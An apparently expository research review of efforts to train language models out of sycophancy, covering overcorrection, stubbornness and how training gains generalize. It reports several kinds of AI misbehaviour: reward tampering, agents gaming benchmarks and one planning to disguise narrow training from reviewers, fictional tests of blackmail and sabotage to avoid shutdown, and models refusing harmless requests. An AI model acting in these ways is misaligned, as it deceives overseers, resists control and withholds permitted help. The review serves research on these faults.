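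A user's expertise affects praise less than it should. On reasoning questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised about 68% of contributions from users with the lowest expected ability and 51% from those with the highest. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 55% and 60%. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests of moral reasoning and vague philosophical statements, praise remained common at every level of ability, and even experts often received it for ordinary remarks.

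Researchers can also compare demographic groups. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants rated how closely a model's political explanations reflected their own views, and the analysis accounted for their gender and whether they were liberal. Such a comparison can show which groups a model flatters more, but not whether a penalty changed the difference.

A penalty could affect groups of users unequally if the detector works better for some of them. For instance, human raters may recognize flattery of a beginner's essay but not of a specialist's research plan, because they can't judge the plan. Training could then make the model more honest with beginners while still rewarding it for flattering specialists.

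As with topics, an overall average could hide an increase among some users. Suppose a control model is sycophantic toward 40% of beginners and 40% of specialists, and a penalty lowers the rate to 20% for beginners but raises it to 45% for specialists. If specialists make up a tenth of users, the overall rate falls from 40% to 22.5%. To find the increase, a developer would have to give the control and penalized models matched requests from beginners and specialists and report each group's results separately.

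## Replacement by a different fault

A penalty can also make a model less sycophantic but worse in some other way, which is the counterpart of offense displacement. The best-studied example is overcorrection, such as contradicting users who are right or withholding deserved praise. More worryingly, a model might stop flattering users and start cheating.

The detector's false alarms can cause overcorrection. Suppose users are right in 800 of 1,000 conversations, and a model agrees with all 800 of them and with 80 of the 200 who are wrong. The detector flags 90% of the sycophantic agreement (72 answers) and 20% of the justified agreement (160 answers), so more than two thirds of the penalties fall on good answers. If the model can tell when users are right, it is still penalized less often for agreeing with them than for agreeing with users who are wrong. If it can't tell, it will learn to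 agree less with everyone, or to hedge, since a detector of agreement rarely flags a noncommittal answer.

Penalizing praise has the same problem. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that only 4 to 5% of compliments on users' achievements were excessive, so a penalty on all such compliments would remove about 20 acceptable ones for each excessive one. The total amount of praise is also a poor measure of flattery. When users asked for an evaluation, Claude praised them slightly less often, but more of its responses contained excessive praise.

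Developers who test a model only on false claims will miss overcorrection. This invented example compares two models on 100 false claims and 100 true ones:

| | Model that always disagrees | Model that usually judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it accepts | 0 | 10 |
| True claims it rejects | 100 | 5 |
| Total errors | 100 | 15 |

The model that always disagrees gets a perfect score if only the false claims are counted. Its results could even be mistaken for a diffusion of benefits, as the earlier table of outcomes showed.

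Disagreement can be sycophantic. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks that support bridges and roofs. A simulated student insisted that the work was wrong and asked the model not to say it looked right. Even on problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6% and 50% of the correct solutions. But the study didn't include correct work with a neutral question, so it can't show whether the models were deferring to the student or tend to doubt correct work in general. In a model penalized for sycophancy, deference would be remaining sycophancy, while general doubt could be overcorrection.

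### Agreement with true statements

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, looked for overcorrection by testing both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user said in some prompts that cats are better than dogs, and in others the reverse. A model that agrees with both claims is probably deferring to the user, while one that agrees with only one may have a preference. Llama 3 8B, for instance, agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the opposite claim.

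The prompts asked the model to answer like a friend in a casual conversation. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, it usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. On established facts, it almost always rejected the false statement, and it accepted the true one 96% of the time on average.

Buchan then steered the model away from agreement, using a vector computed from the difference between its activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% in the same comparison and by 20% in another analysis. A test using only the false statements would not have shown this loss, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

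The side effect depended heavily on the framing of the prompt. Buchan repeated the test at half the steering strength, with the casual wording and with a neutral question that gave the model no role to play:

| Framing | Agreement on sycophantic topics before steering | Reduction in agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 93% | 3% |
| Neutral | 5% | 30% |

Steering therefore did the most damage where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects agreement with facts. Or the steering vector may have fitted the neutral prompts poorly because he calculated it from casual ones. In either case, a developer who checks for side effects only in conversations where sycophancy occurs could greatly underestimate them.

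The two kinds of agreement occupied largely separate regions of the model's activation space, but Buchan's steering vector overlapped about equally with both. Steering in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* was more selective, perhaps because the researchers computed separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. A training penalty based on a probe could have the same weakness as Buchan's vector if the probe learned only to separate agreement from disagreement.

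Buchan's experiment did not involve training, and its main results come from one small model. He also tried Mistral 7B, but steering lowered its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

### Instructions against sycophancy

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is simpler than steering it, but no more reliable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how much models respond to a user's confidence when the user offers no evidence. They added a remark such as "It is certainly the case" to a yes-or-no debate question, and the opposite remark to a copy of the same question. The sycophancy score is

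*S* = log₁₀[(P(yes | nudged toward yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudged toward no) + τ)],

where τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 60% of questions when nudged toward yes and to 30% when nudged toward no, its score is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of zero means that the nudges make no difference, and a negative score means that the model tends to move away from the user's view. The score can therefore expose a contrarian model, although a model that ignored everything its users said would score a perfect zero.

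Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on debate questions, moral conflicts and choices between two written responses. Sycophancy generally increased with the user's certainty. They then repeated the debate questions with an instruction telling the models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. Much of the sycophancy remained, especially when users sounded most certain. Sycophancy increased in Llama 4 Scout, while Claude Haiku 4.5 became more likely to disagree with the user. The paper is inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.6, describing a partial improvement in one place and overcorrection in another.

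One proposed alternative is to have the model consider the opposite suggestion. The prompt contains ten worked examples in which the model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and decides which side general knowledge favors. It then states what it would say if it ignored the user, and gives a final answer.

This brought most scores close to zero. When users sounded certain, Llama scored 0.06 and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.01, but Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Haiku scored −0.37, which means it said yes only 42% as often when nudged toward yes as when nudged toward no. Haiku had been almost as contrary without intervention, at −0.35, so the method mostly failed to fix an existing fault. Haiku overcorrected more clearly when users sounded moderately certain, with its average falling from about zero to −0.24.

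The models still gave a mix of yes and no answers, so the low scores did not come from repeating one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model tested with added evidence, still responded to it. But the debate questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the method made the models more accurate.

### Stubbornness

A model that resists every objection will also resist the correct ones. Shapira and colleagues, whose pruning experiment reduced capitulation but not praise, argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. In their tests, a false claim influenced the models about equally whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer. If this explanation is right, training a model not to give in could also make it less responsive to good evidence.

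Claude Opus 5 adopted answers suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions would have corrected a wrong answer. Opus may hold its answers more firmly, so this difference doesn't show that reducing sycophancy causes stubbornness.

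Changing a single model is a better test. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions to resist the user's suggestions, the models followed those suggestions less often, but they also followed reliable sources less often, which the instructions did not mention. Across the frontier models, the two reductions correlated at 0.87. Pruning the weights that supported capitulation also made two smaller models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

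The closest test of a training penalty comes from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used DPO to teach four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without evidence. They then showed each model passages supporting the right answer to questions it had got wrong, and measured how often it corrected itself. Another version of the training also rewarded the model for accepting such evidence. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions, in percentage points:

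| Training | Gives up a correct answer under pressure | Corrects an error given a reference note | Corrects an error when the user asserts the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Resist pressure and accept evidence | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training only to resist pressure made this model much more stubborn, while the combined training kept most of the benefit without this side effect. The other results were less dramatic. In three of the models, resistance training reduced capitulation on all four datasets, but at least one measure of self-correction got worse in nine of those 12 cases, sometimes by only one to three points. In the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, the training failed and capitulation increased on every dataset.

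Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to shared components. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. They also found a cosine similarity of around 0.6 between the activation directions for the two behaviors. This is weaker evidence, because Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a similarity of 0.785 in a related comparison but withdrew the measurement after randomly shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

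Lee's results suggest that some of the apparent trade-off comes from cutting off the model's reasoning. He asked multiple-choice questions, objected to each answer without giving a reason, and let the model reply before recording its final choice. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, the objection changes accuracy by

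Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

When replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A developer who counted only abandoned answers would have preferred the short replies, even though they left the model less accurate.

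Steering could cut capitulation in the same model from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5% and did not improve accuracy. Lee ran that test without letting the model reason first, so steering might be more selective with full replies. He also tried steering only when a classifier predicted that the original answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points if the classifier had always been correct.

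### Training on users who are right

Developers can train against overcorrection by including cases where the user is right. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training models only to resist persuasion lowered the rate at which they adopted misinformation by 46 percentage points. But these models did poorly when someone tried to talk them out of a wrong answer. Training models to both resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion gave the best overall results. The A3 system, covered in the next section, also uses cases where the user is right.

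Including such cases doesn't always work. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the combined training improved resistance to pressure and both measures of self-correction in only nine of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well, improved on all three measures for just one dataset.

Rewarding correct answers rather than disagreement may also help. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMART, a method that searches for different ways of reasoning about a question, then rewards both the correct answer and the steps that make the model more certain of it. SMART raised the accuracy of three small models from 12–18% to 50–60% when users challenged correct answers.

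Beigi and colleagues measured overcorrection by having a user tentatively suggest the right answer to 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with false claims accepted 27 to 47% of these corrections, compared with 65 to 80% for models trained with SMART. The user gave no evidence, so a model could do well on both tests only by recognizing which suggestions were right. The comparison does not include untreated models, so it can't show how much the fine-tuning reduced the acceptance rate.

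### From flattery to cheating

Penalizing sycophancy could also lead a model to a worse way of earning reward dishonestly, though an early experiment suggested the opposite. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded misbehavior, beginning with political flattery. Some of the models later tampered with the code that calculated their own reward. Training away the sycophancy reduced the tampering but did not end it, which is a partial diffusion of benefits rather than displacement.

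*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training a model to reinforce its most consistent answers reliably reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. The paper suggests this happens because hacks tend to be specific to a task, such as passing one particular test, whereas agreeing with the user works almost anywhere. Consistent with this explanation, two models of different sizes diverged about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts.

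The training did not target sycophancy, so the increase in sycophancy was not displacement caused by a penalty on it. The increase was strongest in base models and nearly absent in instruction-tuned ones, so the main risk is to developers who apply consistency training before the rest of post-training.

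## Training methods whose gains spread beyond the penalized cases

Training against sycophancy on one topic reduces it on others only if the model learns a sufficiently general rule, and the training examples often fit several rules. Suppose a developer trains a model only on users who make false medical claims. A model that corrects them all could have learned any of these rules:

| Rule | False medical claims | False legal claims | True medical claims |
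|---|---|---|---|
| Reject medical claims | Corrects | Still endorses | Wrongly rejects |
| Contradict the user | Corrects | Corrects | Wrongly rejects |
| Check the claim, then answer | Corrects | Corrects | Accepts |

All three rules earn the same reward in training, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the third. Adding false legal claims would lower the reward for the first rule, and adding true claims would lower it for the first two. Broad training data should therefore make the gains more likely to spread, but it can't guarantee that they will, because a model may learn a separate response for each topic. Data that varies only the topic also teaches the model little about overpraise or omitted warnings.

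### Turning one failure into many

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an AI agent that starts from one bad answer from a model and looks for related situations in which the model fails. The agent writes a hypothesis about what in the prompt caused the failure. It then changes one or two things, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation, and measures how often the new kind of prompt causes the same failure. These results guide its next hypothesis. Ten rounds produced 50 to 60 hypotheses, each with 20 prompts meant to cause the failure and 20 similar but harmless ones.

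In most of the sycophancy prompts, a user rejects a correct factual answer. In the harmless versions, the model's earlier answer was wrong and the user is right to object. The model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second, so it can't succeed by always resisting or always giving in. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses using instructions that stated what the model should have done, so it didn't have to work out who was right.

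The agent set aside about a tenth of the hypotheses for a final test, choosing ones that differed markedly from the rest. It then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on examples from the others, mixed with the model's own answers to ordinary prompts to preserve its general skills. Over 30 attempts, it adjusted the mixture and training settings based on the results.

On the held-out hypotheses, the trained model gave in to 5.3% of the mistaken objections and wrongly resisted 1.1% of the justified ones. These figures probably rest on 100 to 120 prompts of each kind, so the true rate of giving in could plausibly be from 3% to 11%. When the researchers put 20 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, the model gave in 35% of the time.

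The same agent wrote the training and held-out hypotheses, so they may share patterns that real conversations lack. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used an outside benchmark, on which sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. The published error margins give a range of about 19 to 33 percentage points for this reduction. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 52.9% to 52.4%.

This looks like a diffusion of benefits, although the comparison is with the model before training, not with a control model. Training on the ordinary data alone would probably have changed little, because that data consisted of the model's own answers. A developer who looked only at the held-out hypotheses would have thought the problem nearly solved, but the model was still sycophantic in 42% of the outside test.

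### When older data made sycophancy worse

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on data from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). That data adds users' opinions to public language-processing tasks and trains the model not to let the opinions affect its answers. Wei and colleagues developed it for Google's PaLM models, which agreed with plainly false sums if the user did, even though they could otherwise identify the sums as false. In Qwen, however, the data increased sycophancy on both sets of A3 tests and on an outside benchmark.

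One possible reason is that the two datasets train different skills. In Wei and colleagues' data, users state an opinion along with the question, while in most of A3's conversations, users reject an answer the model has already given. In Llama 3.1 8B, stated opinions and expressions of doubt act through different attention heads. If Qwen works similarly, training on one may do little to reduce sycophancy in response to the other.

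This could explain why sycophancy didn't fall, but not why it rose. The rise might be displacement, since it followed training against sycophancy and appeared outside the trained cases. But the training settings could also have caused it, because the researchers chose them for A3's data and reused them for the older data. Unsuitable settings can badly damage a model. When the researchers tried their Qwen settings on Llama 3.1 8B with a random mixture of A3's data, the model's score on the general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. A control model trained with the same settings on neutral examples would help separate the two explanations.

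A3 improved Llama much less. To protect the model's general skills, the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training and sycophancy data for the other 15%. The rate of giving in fell by a little over two percentage points, and the rate of wrongly resisting fell by about six. Broad data seems to have little effect if the model can't be trained on enough of it without losing other abilities.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of breadth. A3's data differed from the older data in variety, but also in the form of the conversations, in whether it included justified objections, and in how well the training settings suited it. A cleaner test would train one model on a single A3 hypothesis and another on 40, with the same number of examples for each.

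### Optimizing several benchmarks at once

Developers can also encourage general improvement by requiring progress on several tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten faults, including sycophancy. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training programs, and saw one another's results. Each program had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model, which for sycophancy was Qwen3.5-2B. The agents knew which benchmarks they would be scored on but could not see the test questions.

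For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

*c* = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They then combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean. With three benchmarks, this is

*G* = (*c*₁ · *c*₂ · *c*₃)^(1/3).

Suppose one method closes 60% of the gap on the first benchmark and none of it on the other two, while another closes 20% on all three. Both have an ordinary average of 20%, but the geometric mean is 0% for the first method and 20% for the second. A method that worsens results on any benchmark also scores zero, so an agent can't raise its score by reducing sycophancy on one benchmark while increasing it on another.

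The geometric mean also encourages developers to work on the weakest result. Raising one benchmark from 2% to 3% increases *G* by about 14%, while raising it from 60% to 61% adds only 0.6%. But the formula accounts only for what the benchmarks measure. Once a benchmark counts toward the score, it is part of the treated area, so the developer needs a different test as a buffer.

The researchers kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The one for sycophancy contained conversations in which users kept pressing a false assumption. The top-scoring method did better than the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations and plays the user for up to five turns while a judge looks for the worst behavior. The selected methods improved on the original model in nearly all of these audits. The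 gains on the hidden benchmarks also held when the researchers applied the methods to larger models.

The best method for sycophancy closed 26.4% of the gap. According to Anthropic, the results for the ten faults ranged from 26% to 96%, so sycophancy's was the lowest. The 26.4% figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of more than 150 noisy results.

### What happened with only one benchmark

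Chen and colleagues tested the value of using several benchmarks on two other faults. The first was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or other data it processes. A team of agents that optimized a single benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third, where the figure was −11.9%.

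The other test involved jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams each optimized for a different benchmark and improved substantially on it. On the benchmarks a team had not optimized for, the average change from its winning method was close to zero. One benchmark improved and two got worse.

Using a single benchmark also increased the reward for overcorrection. Two of the three jailbreak benchmarks gave models higher scores for refusing more requests of every kind. On one of them, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal had closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A sycophancy benchmark made up entirely of false claims similarly rewards models for disagreeing with everything.

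The researchers did not repeat this experiment for sycophancy, but another of their results suggests that high benchmark scores can be misleading there too. In a second search, agents could train a model only if a judge found the proposed method original enough. The winning sycophancy method from this search had a higher combined score across several benchmarks than the first search's winner, but it did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

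The agents sometimes tried to train for the test. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In one, an agent noticed that its planned data resembled the sycophancy benchmark and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. This shows how varied wording can disguise narrow training, although neither copying a benchmark's format nor misleading the reviewer ever produced one of the top three methods.

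### More varied data or a better training signal

About 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on Wei and colleagues' idea. The failure of the older dataset in the A3 experiment therefore doesn't discredit the idea behind it.

To find out what mattered most, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions. Two searches allowed only supervised fine-tuning, one with public datasets and the other with any data the agents could construct. A third also allowed self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. In one version of this technique, the teacher sees only the question, while the model in training also sees the user's opinion. Training then minimizes

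KL(π(answer | question and opinion) ‖ π₀(answer | question)),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the teacher. This teaches the model to answer as it would have if the user had expressed no opinion.

The table shows the percentage of the gap that the best method closed. The three benchmarks test feedback on users' work, judgments about personal conflicts, and factual answers. Chen and colleagues do not give separate figures for the factual benchmark, so the table shows the values that the overall scores imply for it.

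| What the agents could use | Feedback | Personal conflicts | Factual answers (implied) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 41.0 | 1.5 | About 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning on any data | 37.0 | 1.1 | About 2 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning on any data, with self-distillation | 61.9 | 12.9 | About 8 | 18.7 |
| Any method | 67.7 | 33.3 | About 8 | 26.4 |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced sycophancy in feedback but left most other sycophancy in place. Freedom to create any kind of data didn't help, but self-distillation raised the overall score about fourfold. The unrestricted agents improved it further by steering the teacher's activations away from sycophancy, which gave the model better answers to imitate. For most of the ten faults, including sycophancy, higher-scoring methods did not use more examples.

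These results complicate the case for training on varied examples. Such examples can show a model that a narrow rule is wrong, but the training signal must also make the general rule easy to learn. Self-distillation does this by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion, whatever the topic. Each row comes from a single search, and the researchers did not test the restricted methods on the hidden benchmark or with Petri. The table therefore shows how evenly each approach improved the three target benchmarks, but not how far its benefits spread beyond them.

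Self-distillation can also preserve sycophancy that the teacher shares with the original model. If the original model overpraises every business plan, whatever the user thinks of it, the teacher will too, and the model will learn to keep doing so. Steering the teacher may reduce this problem, but only for the kinds of sycophancy that the steering affects.

The figures implied by the table are another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The benchmark closest to that definition appears to have improved least, with more than 90% of the gap remaining. The researchers deliberately chose a hidden benchmark that shared the original mechanism, so it tested the same behavior in a new setting. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the training would reduce a kind of sycophancy missing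 from the target benchmarks, such as exaggerated compliments about the user.

### Improving several faults together

Chen and colleagues also looked for trade-offs between faults, which could reveal offense displacement. Over a week, 12 agents trained GLM-4-32B and another 12 trained Qwen 2.5 72B. Petri scored each new version on ten faults, including deception, misinformation, emotional reliance and a combined category of sycophancy and delusion.

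Of 340 versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all ten faults, as did 141 of 227 versions of the larger one. Small losses were common, and 135 versions of the smaller model became somewhat more willing to give harmful help. But only two versions of either model became significantly worse on any of the ten faults. Reducing one fault therefore didn't generally require worsening another, at least when the agents were optimizing all of them.

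The more serious trade-off was with helpfulness. The best acceptable version of the smaller model closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another version closed 64.5%, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests, which they checked separately.

The checks on general ability were less sensitive. In the main experiments, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers accepted these methods because drops of that size could occur by chance on a 200-prompt test. The general tests covered mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, but did not measure whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

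### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Training examples can also show a model why an answer is right, which may help it in situations that look quite different from those examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using more dramatic faults than sycophancy. In fictional tests, Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague to achieve a goal or avoid a shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved.

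The researchers first trained the assistant on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which it always declined the chance to misbehave. This reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted correctly in both datasets but gave better reasons in the second.

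In a third dataset, users described ethical dilemmas and asked for advice, and none of the examples tested the assistant's own conduct. For example, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asked whether automated defenses should be able to act more widely without human approval. The assistant explained the competing considerations and suggested ways to respond faster without giving up oversight.

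This dataset matched the best results from the test-like examples with 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on it also did better in a separate, broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution more closely. The misconduct rate was about 1% with that step and 19% without it.

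Training on test-like examples improved test scores but not broader audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test then no longer reveals a problem that remains elsewhere. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kinds of training.

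None of these experiments measured sycophancy, but the warning about tests applies to it too. If a developer trains a model on conversations that resemble a sycophancy benchmark, a better score on that benchmark is weak evidence that the model is less sycophantic in other conversations. The benchmark is also no longer as useful for detecting sycophancy.

The benefit of teaching reasons may carry over too, though this is less certain. For the user who plans to sell sandwiches for less than they cost to make, a training example could say only that the plan will lose money. A fuller example could add that the user is about to risk their savings and needs to know about the loss before opening the shop. That reason also counts against leaving out the loss or praising the plan's originality instead, so a model that learned it might avoid several forms of sycophancy. Anthropic's training on relationship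 advice, which graded responses against the constitution, is consistent with this idea but didn't test it, because there was no control model.

The benefit may be smaller for sycophancy. A model can usually identify blackmail as wrong, but it may fail to detect that its praise for a poem is too generous, and its reasoning sometimes helps justify agreement. Developers could test the idea by training two models on the same corrections, with explanations included for only one, and comparing how the models praise work, what they omit and how they respond to users who are right.

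### What the model learned before

Different models can learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model specification, which describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. A model fine-tuned on corrections of false medical claims might likewise learn a lesson about medicine, about honesty or about disagreeing with users, depending on its earlier training.

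Kutasov and colleagues found that documents of this kind can also change behavior without examples of the specific situation. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the advantage of such training persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

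More varied training conversations also helped during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to conversations in which users made harmful requests. Although the model never needed the tools and the users' messages stayed the same, its behavior in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved slightly but significantly faster. For sycophancy, this suggests varying the setting as well as the claims, for example by adding user profiles, long conversations or a developer's instructions.

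In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If training against sycophancy had the same limitation, some sycophancy would remain in other contexts. Lindsey was making a general judgment and did not measure sycophancy. His judgment doesn't contradict the successes that Kutasov and colleagues reported seven months earlier, but it suggests that they are not yet typical.
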